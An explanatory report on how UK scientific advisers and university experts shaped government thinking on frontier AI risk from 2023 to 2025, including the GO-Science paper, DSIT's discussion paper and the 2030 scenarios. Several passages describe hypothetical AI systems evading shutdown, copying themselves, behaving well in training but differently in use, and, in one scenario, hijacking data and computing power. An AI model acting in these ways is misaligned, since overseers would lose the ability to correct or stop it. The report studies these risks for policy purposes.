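# University scientists in UK government advice on frontier AI risk, 2023 to 2025

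## How scientific advice reaches UK ministers, and the events of 2023

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the months before it, ministers and officials asked scientists, many of them at universities, what the most capable AI systems might soon be able to do and how much harm could follow. Some contributed to a paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which prepares scientific advice for ministers. Some worked for or advised the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Others gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (the Lords committee). After the summit, an international group of experts wrote a scientific report on the same questions.

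A professor who comments on a draft for officials follows different rules from one who answers questions at a public hearing in the Lords, and leaves different records, even if the two hold the same opinion.

### Advice inside government

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser is the most senior scientist in the system. Professor Dame Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist, has held the post since 2023. Harold Wilson appointed the first adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966. The adviser reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, according to *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Unlike the chief medical officer's role, the post has no basis in statute. Sir John Beddington, who held it from 2008 to 2013, described it as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion".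 On that view, the adviser's job is to find experts on a subject and carry their views, including their disagreements, to ministers.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) conveys much of the scientific advice that reaches ministers. It describes itself as operationally independent, although administratively it is part of a ministry, currently the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. It studies long-term trends, gathers experts for rapid roundtables and co-ordinates the chief scientific advisers whom most ministries employ. Besides these salaried advisers, there are more than 70 scientific advisory committees and councils, whose members advise on matters from drug misuse to emergencies.

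Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), independent advisers should be free from political interference. They may publish their research, talk to the press and make their advice public even when it appears to contradict policy, subject to ordinary confidentiality. They in turn accept that science is only part of what ministers must weigh. Ministers can decide against the advice, but they should then explain their reasons publicly and represent the evidence accurately. These principles don't cover employed advisers, departmental chief scientific advisers or other civil servants, who work under separate codes of conduct, so an academic who takes a government job comes under different rules.

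Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), members of formally constituted committees declare their interests, which the secretariat publishes, and withdraw from discussions where they have a conflict. The chair must ensure that the committee considers the full range of scientific opinion, "including unorthodox and contrary scientific views".

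Much of the AI advice of 2023 fits this scheme badly. The Government Office for Science (2023) drew on more than 50 experts between April and September for its paper on future risks, but wrote the text itself. DSIT showed its main paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, to an expert review panel of eight, and stated in the acknowledgements that the panel had only offered comments and that the paper did not represent its members' views. The Taskforce's advisory board included both serving security officials and outside scientists. A name in the acknowledgements of a government paper is good evidence that officials consulted that person, but weak evidence that they took the advice.

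### Evidence to Parliament

A select committee is a small group of members of one House, typically about twelve in the Lords, who investigate and report on a subject. Most Commons committees scrutinise a particular ministry, while Lords committees cover broader subjects. A committee chooses its own question, unlike advisers inside government, who usually answer questions set by ministers or officials.

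The UK Parliament's *Lords select committees* describes how an inquiry usually runs. The committee issues a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. It then questions witnesses, generally in public, before meeting in private to discuss the evidence and agree a report. The government must respond in writing, and the House may debate the report.

The government need not do what a committee recommends. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, it has undertaken to reply within two months "when possible" and may ask for longer. Replies are often late. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), the Leader of the House, Baroness Smith of Basildon, counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024 that had gone past the recommended time without a reply. The government took three months to respond to the inquiry into language models. The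 UK Parliament's publication list for the inquiry, *Large language models*, dates the report 2 February 2024 and the response 2 May.

Each route has a drawback for anyone trying to trace influence. Scientists inside government can reach officials while a policy is still in draft, but the exchange often leaves no public record beyond a list of names. Committee witnesses speak under their own names, and readers can compare their evidence with the committee's report and the government's reply, but these witnesses are further from the decision.

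### The terms of the debate

*Frontier AI* was the government's chosen term in 2023 for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. GO-Science defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. A model therefore drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*, a trade-press report from September 2023, instead describes frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could have dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety and global security. Under the definition in UKTN, calling a model frontier AI already implies that it could be dangerous, which GO-Science's definition leaves open to dispute.

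A *large language model* (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text to understand and produce language. *Foundation models* are a wider class that also includes systems trained on images, video or audio.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparable permanent loss of humanity's future. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large loss of life or damage that falls short of that. For example, a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with the help of an AI system would be catastrophic if it killed fifty million people and existential if it left no survivors. Public statements in 2023 often mentioned the two risks together, which makes it easy to mistake a warning about one for a warning about the other.

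*Loss of control* means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts harmfully. For example, a trading program might copy itself to other computers and keep trading after its operators have tried to shut it down. The term covers harm of any size. According to a passage from the DSIT discussion paper quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, the risk becomes catastrophic only if an AI gains some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones, whether people give it that control or it acquires it by itself. DSIT called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

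### The events, March 2023 to February 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems |
| 29 March 2023 | The government presents its AI White Paper to Parliament |
| 24 April 2023 | The government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
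| 7 June 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the summit |
| 7 July 2023 | The Lords committee opens its inquiry into large language models |
| 4 September 2023 | The government publishes five objectives for the summit |
| 7 September 2023 | The Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 25 October 2023 | The DSIT discussion paper and the GO-Science paper appear |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |
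| 2 February 2024 | The Lords committee publishes its report |
| 2 May 2024 | The government's reply to the committee appears |
| January 2025 | The international scientific report appears in full |
| February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute (AISI), successor to the Taskforce, becomes the AI Security Institute |

At first, the government's main concern was to avoid regulating too soon. Its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators were to apply them, initially without a statutory duty to do so. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". The framework focused more on the uses of AI than on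 the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which presents very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". University scientists were prominent among them, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The letter is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March, the same day as the White Paper.

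Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The list of signatories is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues would have refused. No minister had asked for the statement or the earlier letter, so both counted as public speech under the rules for scientific advice.

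Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that dozens of leading experts had warned "last week" of a danger to humanity similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. It also mentioned Sunak's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and talks among the G7 countries at Hiroshima. Scientists were one of several influences, and the release does not show which mattered most.

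The Taskforce's focus shifted from adoption towards risk over the same months. Ministers had first announced it in March, in a review of foreign and security policy. The government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, promised safe and reliable AI but mostly concerned adoption: national capability, procurement, and pilots in public services within six months. On 18 June the government named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, and its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research before the summit a key focus. By September ministers were telling Parliament, in *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the Taskforce's new name acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The shift came soon after the two open letters, which may have influenced it, though the company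 chiefs' visits to Downing Street in the same period could also have done so.

Meanwhile the Lords committee had begun a narrower inquiry. It wanted to know what the country should do about language models over the next one to three years, and whether the White Paper dealt with them adequately, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023). GO-Science was looking as far ahead as 2030, so scientists who responded to both were answering different questions. A short horizon gives more weight to harms that are already close.

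The order of events in the autumn also bears on any claim of influence. The government published the summit's five objectives seven weeks before the two papers that were meant to inform its discussions. Since GO-Science had been consulting experts since April, their views could have reached officials earlier, but the published papers themselves came too late to shape the objectives. (The press release for the papers, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, carries the date 25 October on its page and 26 October in its text, the day of a speech by Sunak.)

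AISI replaced the Taskforce at the time of the summit. The AI Taskforce in Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026) is a later, unconnected body chaired by Vallance, McLean's predecessor as Chief Scientific Adviser.

In its 2024 response to the consultation on its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government wrote that the DSIT and GO-Science reports "laid the groundwork for an international agreement" on evaluating the scientific basis for AI safety. A government has reasons to present its policy as the product of research, so the claim needs checking against what university scientists advised, when they advised it, and what their advice changed.

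## The Government Office for Science paper on future risks of frontier AI

On 28 November 2023, nearly four weeks after the summit, Angela McLean told the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that DSIT's discussion paper for the summit was "a sort of call to arms", while its appendix, written by GO-Science, was "a piece of honest brokerage" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said the GO-Science writers had tried to set out people's differing views. McLean was praising her own office, and some of the writers were sitting behind her, but both papers are public, so readers can check her comparison.

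The appendix is *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), a paper by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science). Most of the paper is about other subjects, but newspapers focused on one sentence stating that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI.

### Honest brokers and advocates

Roger Pielke, a political scientist then at the University of Colorado, gave the phrase its current meaning in his 2007 book, *The Honest Broker*. The opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, asks the reader to imagine a visitor who wants a local's help in choosing where to eat. An issue advocate would recommend one restaurant and try to persuade the visitor to eat there. An honest broker would describe the places open that evening, with their prices and distances, and leave the choice to the visitor. A science arbiter would wait for factual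 questions, such as which kitchen serves fish, and answer only those. The fourth type, the pure scientist, takes no interest in the decision.

The book defines honest brokerage as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in Adler, *Devaluing Science*, 2007). Adler explains that brokers and advocates both take part in the decision, but a broker has no stake in the outcome.

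In the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), Pielke calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy, though one that threatens to crowd out the honest broker. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists press for a policy while claiming only to report the science. In a later essay of the same title, he recommends leaving brokerage to committees, since one person rarely knows everything relevant and everyone has biases. A committee doesn't guarantee honest brokerage, however. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, Pielke accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the largest expert bodies in the world, of stealth advocacy.

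McLean used the phrase more loosely than Pielke, whose broker lays out courses of action. McLean was talking about a range of opinions, and a minister can receive a fair account of a scientific dispute without learning what the options are. GO-Science wrote that its work was not a policy paper and did not set out policy responses. By Pielke's definitions, that is closer to science arbitration, because officials wanted to know what experts thought frontier AI might do and GO-Science told them.

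GO-Science openly stated a few preferences of its own in the paper. It wrote that neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable future ones "would be inefficient", and that agreed measures of dangerous capabilities would be helpful. It also reported that most of the experts it spoke to thought some policy intervention was necessary.

### How GO-Science wrote the paper

Between April and September 2023, GO-Science staff read the literature and consulted experts, who gave advice, joined workshops or commented on drafts, "often with unreasonable deadlines". The acknowledgements list people from universities, AI companies and public bodies, with a note that the text does not necessarily reflect any individual contributor's views. The paper opens with a disclaimer that it is not a statement of government policy.

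GO-Science acknowledged that many of the paper's references were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. It had concentrated on technical questions and thought that more behavioural and social science would have improved the paper. It hoped readers would challenge its conclusions.

A more serious limitation is that the paper does not give the number of experts who held each view. "Some experts", "many experts" and "several" appear throughout without counts or names, so a reader cannot tell whether "many" means fifteen people or forty, or whether the computer scientists disagreed with the philosophers, or the professors with the company researchers. GO-Science could fairly answer that it had not run a survey, and that counting views among people it had picked itself would have given a false impression of precision. Still, a minister could read an accurate summary of every view and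 get the wrong idea of how common each one is.

### Emergence and the path to general AI

The models of October 2023 had uneven abilities. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 11% on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20% on a harder school competition. The version of GPT-4 that could process images identified a death cap mushroom correctly from a photograph but mistook the chemical structure of xylazine, an animal sedative, for that of vitamin B1.

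The experts disagreed about whether such abilities were *emergent*, meaning that nobody designed them into a model and they appear only above a certain size. GO-Science's example was arithmetic, which researchers had reported in large language models but not in smaller ones. Some experts doubted that the abilities were emergent and thought the models were following instructions in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, or matching patterns memorised from their training data.

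If new abilities appear without warning as models grow, policymakers cannot rely on detailed forecasts of the next model. Prohibition also becomes harder, because a law against building a program that copies itself across the internet is much less use when a program acquires that ability without any engineer intending it.

GO-Science left the argument open, but reasoned that an ability that worked reliably across many uses would be evidence, wherever it came from, that current designs were at least part of the way to systems that could do many human tasks. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath whose research the government had cited, went much further in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. He argued that in-context learning, memory and linguistic skill together explain what language models can do, and that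 the models therefore have no emergent reasoning abilities and people can deploy them without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities or an existential threat.

The last step of this argument is doubtful. His result, if correct, is a good reason to expect fewer surprises from larger language models. It does not apply to systems of a different design, abilities that developers add on purpose, or the danger that people come to depend on systems they don't understand, which can arise without emergent reasoning.

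GO-Science's glossary defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a machine capability that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. The experts held two broad views of how the models of 2023 might lead to AGI, with some people in between. Some thought that more computing power, data and money would keep producing breakthroughs with the existing kind of model. Others thought that this scaling would run into limits, and that progress would depend on new designs, new algorithms and better hardware.

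The companies were relying on scale to improve their models, and their next models were likely to use about ten times as much computing power in training. GO-Science listed four things that might undermine this strategy: a shortage of computing power, a levelling-off in the returns to scale, a lack of good training data, or slow adoption by customers. This list is more useful to officials than either prediction because they can monitor all four.

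The experts' estimates of when AGI might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. Several experts at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. In published surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of the date by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. GO-Science noted that its own range did not come from a representative sample and only showed how uncertain the experts were.

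The paper also warned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not examine the inner workings of the models. It said commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what people in industry said, in private as well as in public. McLean, by contrast, asked the Communications and Digital Select Committee not to assume that opinion was split between companies and universities. "That is not where the split lies," she said. The two statements are compatible, since McLean was talking about how much harm people expect and GO-Science about how soon they expect AGI.

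GO-Science advised against dwelling on AGI. A model that far surpasses people at some tasks but lags behind them at others could be dangerous without meeting any definition of general intelligence.

### Eight kinds of risk

GO-Science expected future risks to fall into eight categories:

- AI gives new capabilities to someone with malicious aims.
- Someone with no malicious aims applies a model wrongly.
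- A model does its intended job badly, for example by making biased decisions.
- AI systems interact with one another and produce results that nobody intended.
- AI interacts with society, politics or the economy in harmful ways.
- People lose control and oversight of an autonomous model, which then takes harmful actions.
- People rely on AI systems so heavily that they can no longer do without them.
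- Public concern about AI prevents society from gaining the full benefits.

Only one of the eight categories requires a system to act harmfully outside human control. Most are larger versions of problems that already existed in 2023, which is why GO-Science thought that money spent on addressing present harms would also be good preparation for some future ones. The last category differs from the rest because its harm comes from people's caution. Its inclusion suggests that GO-Science took seriously the many experts who, it wrote, "were at pains to point out" the opportunities.

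Eleven of the paper's twenty paragraphs on risk come under the heading of existential risk, and GO-Science referred readers to reports by others for detail on present harms. That is defensible in a paper on future risks, but a minister who judged importance by length would conclude that existential risk deserved the most attention, even though it is the least likely danger.

### The argument about existential risk

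GO-Science defined an existential risk as a risk of "human extinction or societal collapse". This is wider than the usual definition because it includes collapses from which a society might recover.

GO-Science argued that nobody can predict with much confidence how AI will develop, so the evidence is insufficient to rule out that a highly capable future system "could pose an existential threat" if it were misaligned or inadequately controlled. A *misaligned* system pursues its objective in ways that its developers did not intend and that conflict with the limits they set or, more broadly, with human moral norms. The executive summary also lists misuse by people as a possible cause. These statements do not amount to an estimate that the threat is probable.

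GO-Science then reported that many experts thought the likelihood very low and saw few plausible routes to such an outcome. Others objected that nobody can independently test hypothetical capabilities, and feared that the subject would draw attention away from more certain harms. GO-Science cited the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, in which Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield, said there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". Sharkey dismissed the threat for lack of evidence, but GO-Science, looking at much the same thin evidence, would not dismiss it without evidence against it. An experiment on the models of 2023 could not have settled this disagreement over who bears the burden of proof.

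The executive summary changed "very low likelihood" to "highly unlikely". At the back of the paper, GO-Science printed the probability yardstick of the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which defines "highly unlikely" as 10 to 20% and "remote chance" as 0 to 5%. An official who applied the yardstick would conclude that many sceptical experts put the chance of extinction or collapse at 10% or more. The experts almost certainly meant a much lower probability, but GO-Science published no figures from them.

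The remaining premise concerns what a system would need in order to do such damage. Like DSIT, GO-Science thought the system would first need some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance. It would then have to manipulate those systems while making people's countermeasures ineffective. The damage might be indirect, for instance if the system's actions set off a war. The executive summary added that the system would need to be able to avoid being switched off.

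An outcome is less likely if it requires clearing several hurdles. If each of three hurdles had an independent one-in-four chance of being cleared, the chance of clearing all three would be one in 64. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. A system able to seize control of a financial network would probably also be good at resisting shutdown, so multiplying the chances understates the danger.

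The hurdles also fit some routes to catastrophe better than others. GO-Science described three routes that researchers had proposed:

| Route | What happens | Why people cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in ways that harm people | It avoids correction and shutdown |
| Single point of failure | Intense competition leaves one company's model in control of several key systems, which fail in unexpected ways | Those systems lack safety and controllability, and people may misuse them |
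| Overreliance | People gradually hand critical systems to AI that they do not fully understand | They have come to depend on it irreversibly |

A self-improving system that resists being switched off belongs to the first route. Under overreliance, people hand over control for ordinary commercial reasons, and by the time something fails they depend on the system too much to take it back. This doesn't require the system to seize control or hide from its operators, so doubting that machines will go rogue answers only part of the argument.

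The experts thought five capabilities could make an existential threat from AI more likely: agency and autonomy, meaning a model can carry out long tasks without supervision; evading shutdown or oversight, including by copying itself to other computers; co-operating with other highly capable systems; self-improvement; and situational awareness. A model with situational awareness could behave well in training and differently in use, so its testers might miss the danger. The experts disagreed about much else, including when such capabilities might appear, but GO-Science found "some agreement" that these five were the riskiest.

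### What a minister could do with the finding

Taken alone, "cannot be ruled out" gives a minister almost nothing to act on, because it is equally true of a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. To decide how much to spend on a danger, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is, how bad it would be and how far the spending would reduce it. GO-Science's sentence establishes only that the likelihood is above zero. If the danger is human extinction, any likelihood above zero can seem to justify any expense, so the finding cannot help anyone choose between a small research team and a worldwide ban.

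The academics who commented for the Science Media Centre differed on how soon to act, given the uncertainty. Tayyar Madabushi thought it premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats while researchers disagreed so widely. Nicole Wheeler, who works on microbiology and computing at Birmingham, wanted safeguards in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was close, because waiting for evidence of harm would mean acting too late. Anthony Cohn of Leeds thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent" but wanted work on regulation to start at once, since international agreements take a long time to negotiate.

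Even without an agreed probability, uncertainty justifies spending to reduce that uncertainty. Sunak took that course the day after the paper appeared. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that losing control of AI was an unlikely and extreme case, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it, but that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be so serious. He announced an institute to test new models, proposed an international scientific report, and declined to "rush to regulate". He based his case for taking extinction seriously on the Center for AI Safety's statement and the companies' own warnings, and did not quote GO-Science's sentence.

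Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed, calling this view of the science "overly bleak" because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and identifying its social risks. He pointed to the European data protection directive of 1995, which set rules for automated processing long before modern AI. His objection is strong for discrimination and privacy, because lawmakers already know what they want to prevent. It is weaker for loss of control, because no one yet had a reliable test for a system that might cause it.

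GO-Science did offer officials something more practical in its list of possible safeguards. The technical ones were:

- making a model's decisions easier to follow
- aligning models with human values, with defined measures to check the result
- limiting the tools a model can use
- installing tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down
- preventing a model from evading its limits

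The experts disagreed on whether these measures would work. In particular, they disagreed on whether a future model would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown, and therefore on whether developers could build a reliable off switch.

Governments could impose the non-technical safeguards sooner. They could require companies to report large training runs, assess how well they can contain and shut down a model, and be open about the model from development to use. GO-Science warned that transparency and oversight would achieve much less if only a few countries required them.

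These are the beginnings of honest brokerage in Pielke's sense, because a minister could choose to do them. GO-Science had said that it wasn't writing a policy paper, and it did not compare them by cost, speed or how much risk each would remove.

A comparison would have been guesswork anyway because, as GO-Science pointed out, there was no universally agreed way to test for the five dangerous capabilities. McLean made the same point to the Communications and Digital Select Committee when Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked about warning indicators. McLean could have spelled out each stage between a single case of swine flu and a pandemic, but nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe, so nobody knew what to measure. She expected the new institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, to produce one. It has been testing frontier models since November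 2023 and first published an analysis of the results after two years, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### The call to arms

DSIT wrote that it was discussing the risks "in order to galvanize action to mitigate them". The PDF edition of its paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". DSIT acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks overstated, but said it would focus on the evidence for them, which GO-Science had not set out to do.

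The discussion paper opens with the speed of progress. Over the previous decade, the computing power developers used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million, while better algorithms had roughly halved each year the amount needed for a given result. DSIT expected rapid progress to continue for several years and thought AI systems might speed it up by helping with AI research.

The paper then explained why it is hard to make frontier AI safe. Developers cannot write a complex goal fully into code, so they have to teach it indirectly, and the model learns only an approximation. At the time, they had no established standards for testing the trained model. They also do not suffer all the harm their models might cause, much as a factory owner does not suffer all the harm from the factory's pollution, and competition pushes them to release products quickly.

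DSIT grouped the dangers under three headings, two of which were societal harms and misuse. Societal harms included large amounts of unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias. Misuse covered cyberattacks, disinformation, and biological and chemical weapons. DSIT noted that experts disagreed about the size of the weapons risk, and that studies had not yet established whether a language model helps an attacker more than a web search does.

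The third heading, loss of control, is the best place to test McLean's contrast because both papers cover it. DSIT identified two contributing factors. People may hand over more and more decisions until they cannot easily take them back, or AI systems may actively seek influence. To seek influence in this way, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures.

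DSIT looked for early signs of that ability in existing models. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side. In a later survey, they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. No system of the time could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, but researchers had found that AI agents could do some of the tasks involved.

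The DSIT and GO-Science papers describe the same two camps of experts on the likelihood of loss of control, but in opposite order. DSIT first wrote that many experts thought the likelihood very low, and that some considered the subject a distraction from present harms. After a "However", it reported that many other experts thought loss of control a real possibility, perhaps permanent and catastrophic. GO-Science began with the possibility of catastrophe and then introduced the sceptics, also with "However".

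Elsewhere the two papers are worded almost identically. Both include the condition that AI must "be given or gain some control over systems with significant impacts". DSIT followed it with the caveat that the risk was hotly disputed.

The difference is clearer in the conclusions. DSIT conceded that some people thought loss of control very unlikely, but wrote that "regardless of likelihood" the risks required further research. This set aside the question of likelihood, which was what the experts disagreed about. GO-Science left the disagreement open and predicted that the debate was "unlikely to be resolved soon". McLean was right that the papers had different purposes. But DSIT mostly called for research grants and shared standards, and its account of the experts' views was about as balanced as her own office's.

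### What newspapers made of it

The UK government published the two papers alongside a third, on the security risks of generative AI, which drew on intelligence assessments. The government's press release introduced all three together, and reporters had little time to distinguish between them.

*Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*, published by the Irish news site The Journal, correctly named GO-Science as the source of the finding. It also reported the experts' view that the likelihood was very low, and described all three routes to catastrophe. But it said the paper drew on UK intelligence, when it was the security report that did, and it quoted DSIT's material on cyberattacks and useful tasks as though it came from the paper.

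The headline of City AM's *No10* said that Downing Street could not rule out an existential threat. This presented the finding as the prime minister's position, although GO-Science had stated that the paper was not government policy. The article also attributed the view that the threat was highly unlikely to "experts in the Government Office for Science", when officials had only reported the opinion of many outside experts.

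Landi (2023), in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, an explainer in the *Independent*, attributed the sentence to the "Government's summary" and quoted it accurately, but changed "highly unlikely" to "unlikely" in the qualification that followed. On the yardstick at the back of the paper, that raises the chance from 10–20% to 25–35%.

All three articles did include the sceptics, so anyone who read past the headline would have learned that many experts thought the threat unlikely. Specialists' responses were no more consistent. Stuart Armstrong, of the company Aligned AI, cited a page of DSIT's paper when he told the Science Media Centre that the government had made "the bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, thought the speech and the report showed the government's thinking moving away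 from existential risk and towards "more real risks" such as misuse. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, whom GO-Science had consulted, thought the reports summarised the research well. She considered extinction far less likely than disruption to jobs, and wanted more academics from language technology and the social sciences involved in what came next.

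## The five scenarios for 2030 and how they have held up

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, published by the UK government in 2023, states that an existential threat cannot be ruled out, but that alone gives ministers little to plan with. The paper also contains five scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, which GO-Science wrote so that officials could test their plans against each one.

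### Scenarios and forecasts

A *scenario* describes something that could happen, whereas a *forecast* is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. A hospital that plans for a flood, a heatwave and a strike is using three scenarios, and it has made no mistake if none of them happens. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that its scenarios "are not predictions". Its 2026 revision, *AI Scenarios 2030*, left their likelihood out of scope.

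In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, considers what would happen if developers kept scaling up their models at the current pace until 2030. It works out how much computing power, money, data and energy this would take, and predicts what the resulting systems could do in scientific research. Readers will be able to check those predictions in 2030.

In a 2023 paper, GO-Science wrote that numerical forecasts were of limited use for AI because they may leave out what people could achieve by combining several AI systems, how legislation and company culture will change, and whether the public will accept the technology. Forecasters also tend to come from a narrow group of experts, and often expect too much or too little progress.

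The lack of probabilities makes the scenarios less useful for some decisions, however. The Government Office for Science's full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), names three "low regret" areas for policy: reducing bias, improving people's AI skills, and international co-operation. Officials can work on all three without knowing which future is coming. But the report also describes choices that do depend on likelihood. If anyone can download and adapt a powerful model, innovation speeds up and crime increases. A minister deciding whether to allow this needs some idea of how likely the worst outcomes are.

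### How GO-Science built them

GO-Science developed the scenarios using expert workshops and *general morphological analysis*, in which analysts list the possible values of each uncertain factor and then remove the combinations that do not fit together. More than 30 experts from industry and academia and several ministries contributed to the scenarios in the October 2023 paper. Over the whole project, including the full report, GO-Science consulted more than 70 people.

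It began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which were both important and hard to predict:

- capability: what AI systems can do, and how much of it they can do unsupervised
- ownership, constraints and access: who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips or data run short
- safety: whether developers can make systems reliable and keep them under control
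- level and distribution of use: how many people and businesses use AI, and for what
- geopolitical context: how far countries co-operate

A smaller, invented example with three uncertainties makes the next steps easier to follow. Capability may be low, medium or high, access may be closed or open, and co-operation between countries may be weak or strong, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

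Suppose the experts then decide that two pairs of values are incompatible. They think high capability rules out open access, because only rich companies could build such models and they would guard them. They also think open access rules out strong co-operation, because governments could not enforce an agreement about models that anyone can copy. The first judgement removes two combinations and the second removes three, but they have one in common, so four are removed and eight remain.

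| Capability | Closed, weak co-operation | Closed, strong co-operation | Open, weak co-operation | Open, strong co-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | keep | keep | keep | remove |
| Medium | keep | keep | keep | remove |
| High | keep | keep | remove | remove |

If the experts are wrong about high capability and open access, they have thrown out a future that may arrive.

GO-Science gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme values, which it admitted was "unrealistically binary", giving 32 possible combinations. It tested each value against every value of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and shortlisted 13 combinations. Each incompatible pair removes eight of the 32, and as few as four such pairs can be enough to leave 13, so a shortlist like this can depend on a handful of judgements.

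The experts then voted for five scenarios based on their diversity and interest rather than their likelihood. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) reported that, in the workshops, high capability fitted best with closed access, poor safety and weak international co-operation, but none of the five scenarios combines all four. GO-Science staff then wrote a narrative for each scenario, restoring the detail that the two-value scheme had left out.

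### Five difficult futures

*Unpredictable Advanced AI* begins in the late 2020s, when open-source developers combine several AI systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. The large laboratories did not expect this and take some weeks to catch up. Some agents hijack data and computing power to reach their goals. Cyberattacks become more frequent and severe, and terrorist groups try to develop biological weapons, while academics use the same tools to make a series of rapid discoveries.

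In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, a few large technology companies sell systems that are very good at particular jobs, including some physical ones. Most users consider the systems technically safe, but their success increases unemployment and poverty in the affected sectors, and the public turns against AI.

In the *AI "Wild West"* scenario, many suppliers, some in authoritarian states, offer only moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces to commit fraud, hostile states use the same techniques for espionage, and the authorities cannot keep up with the number of cases.

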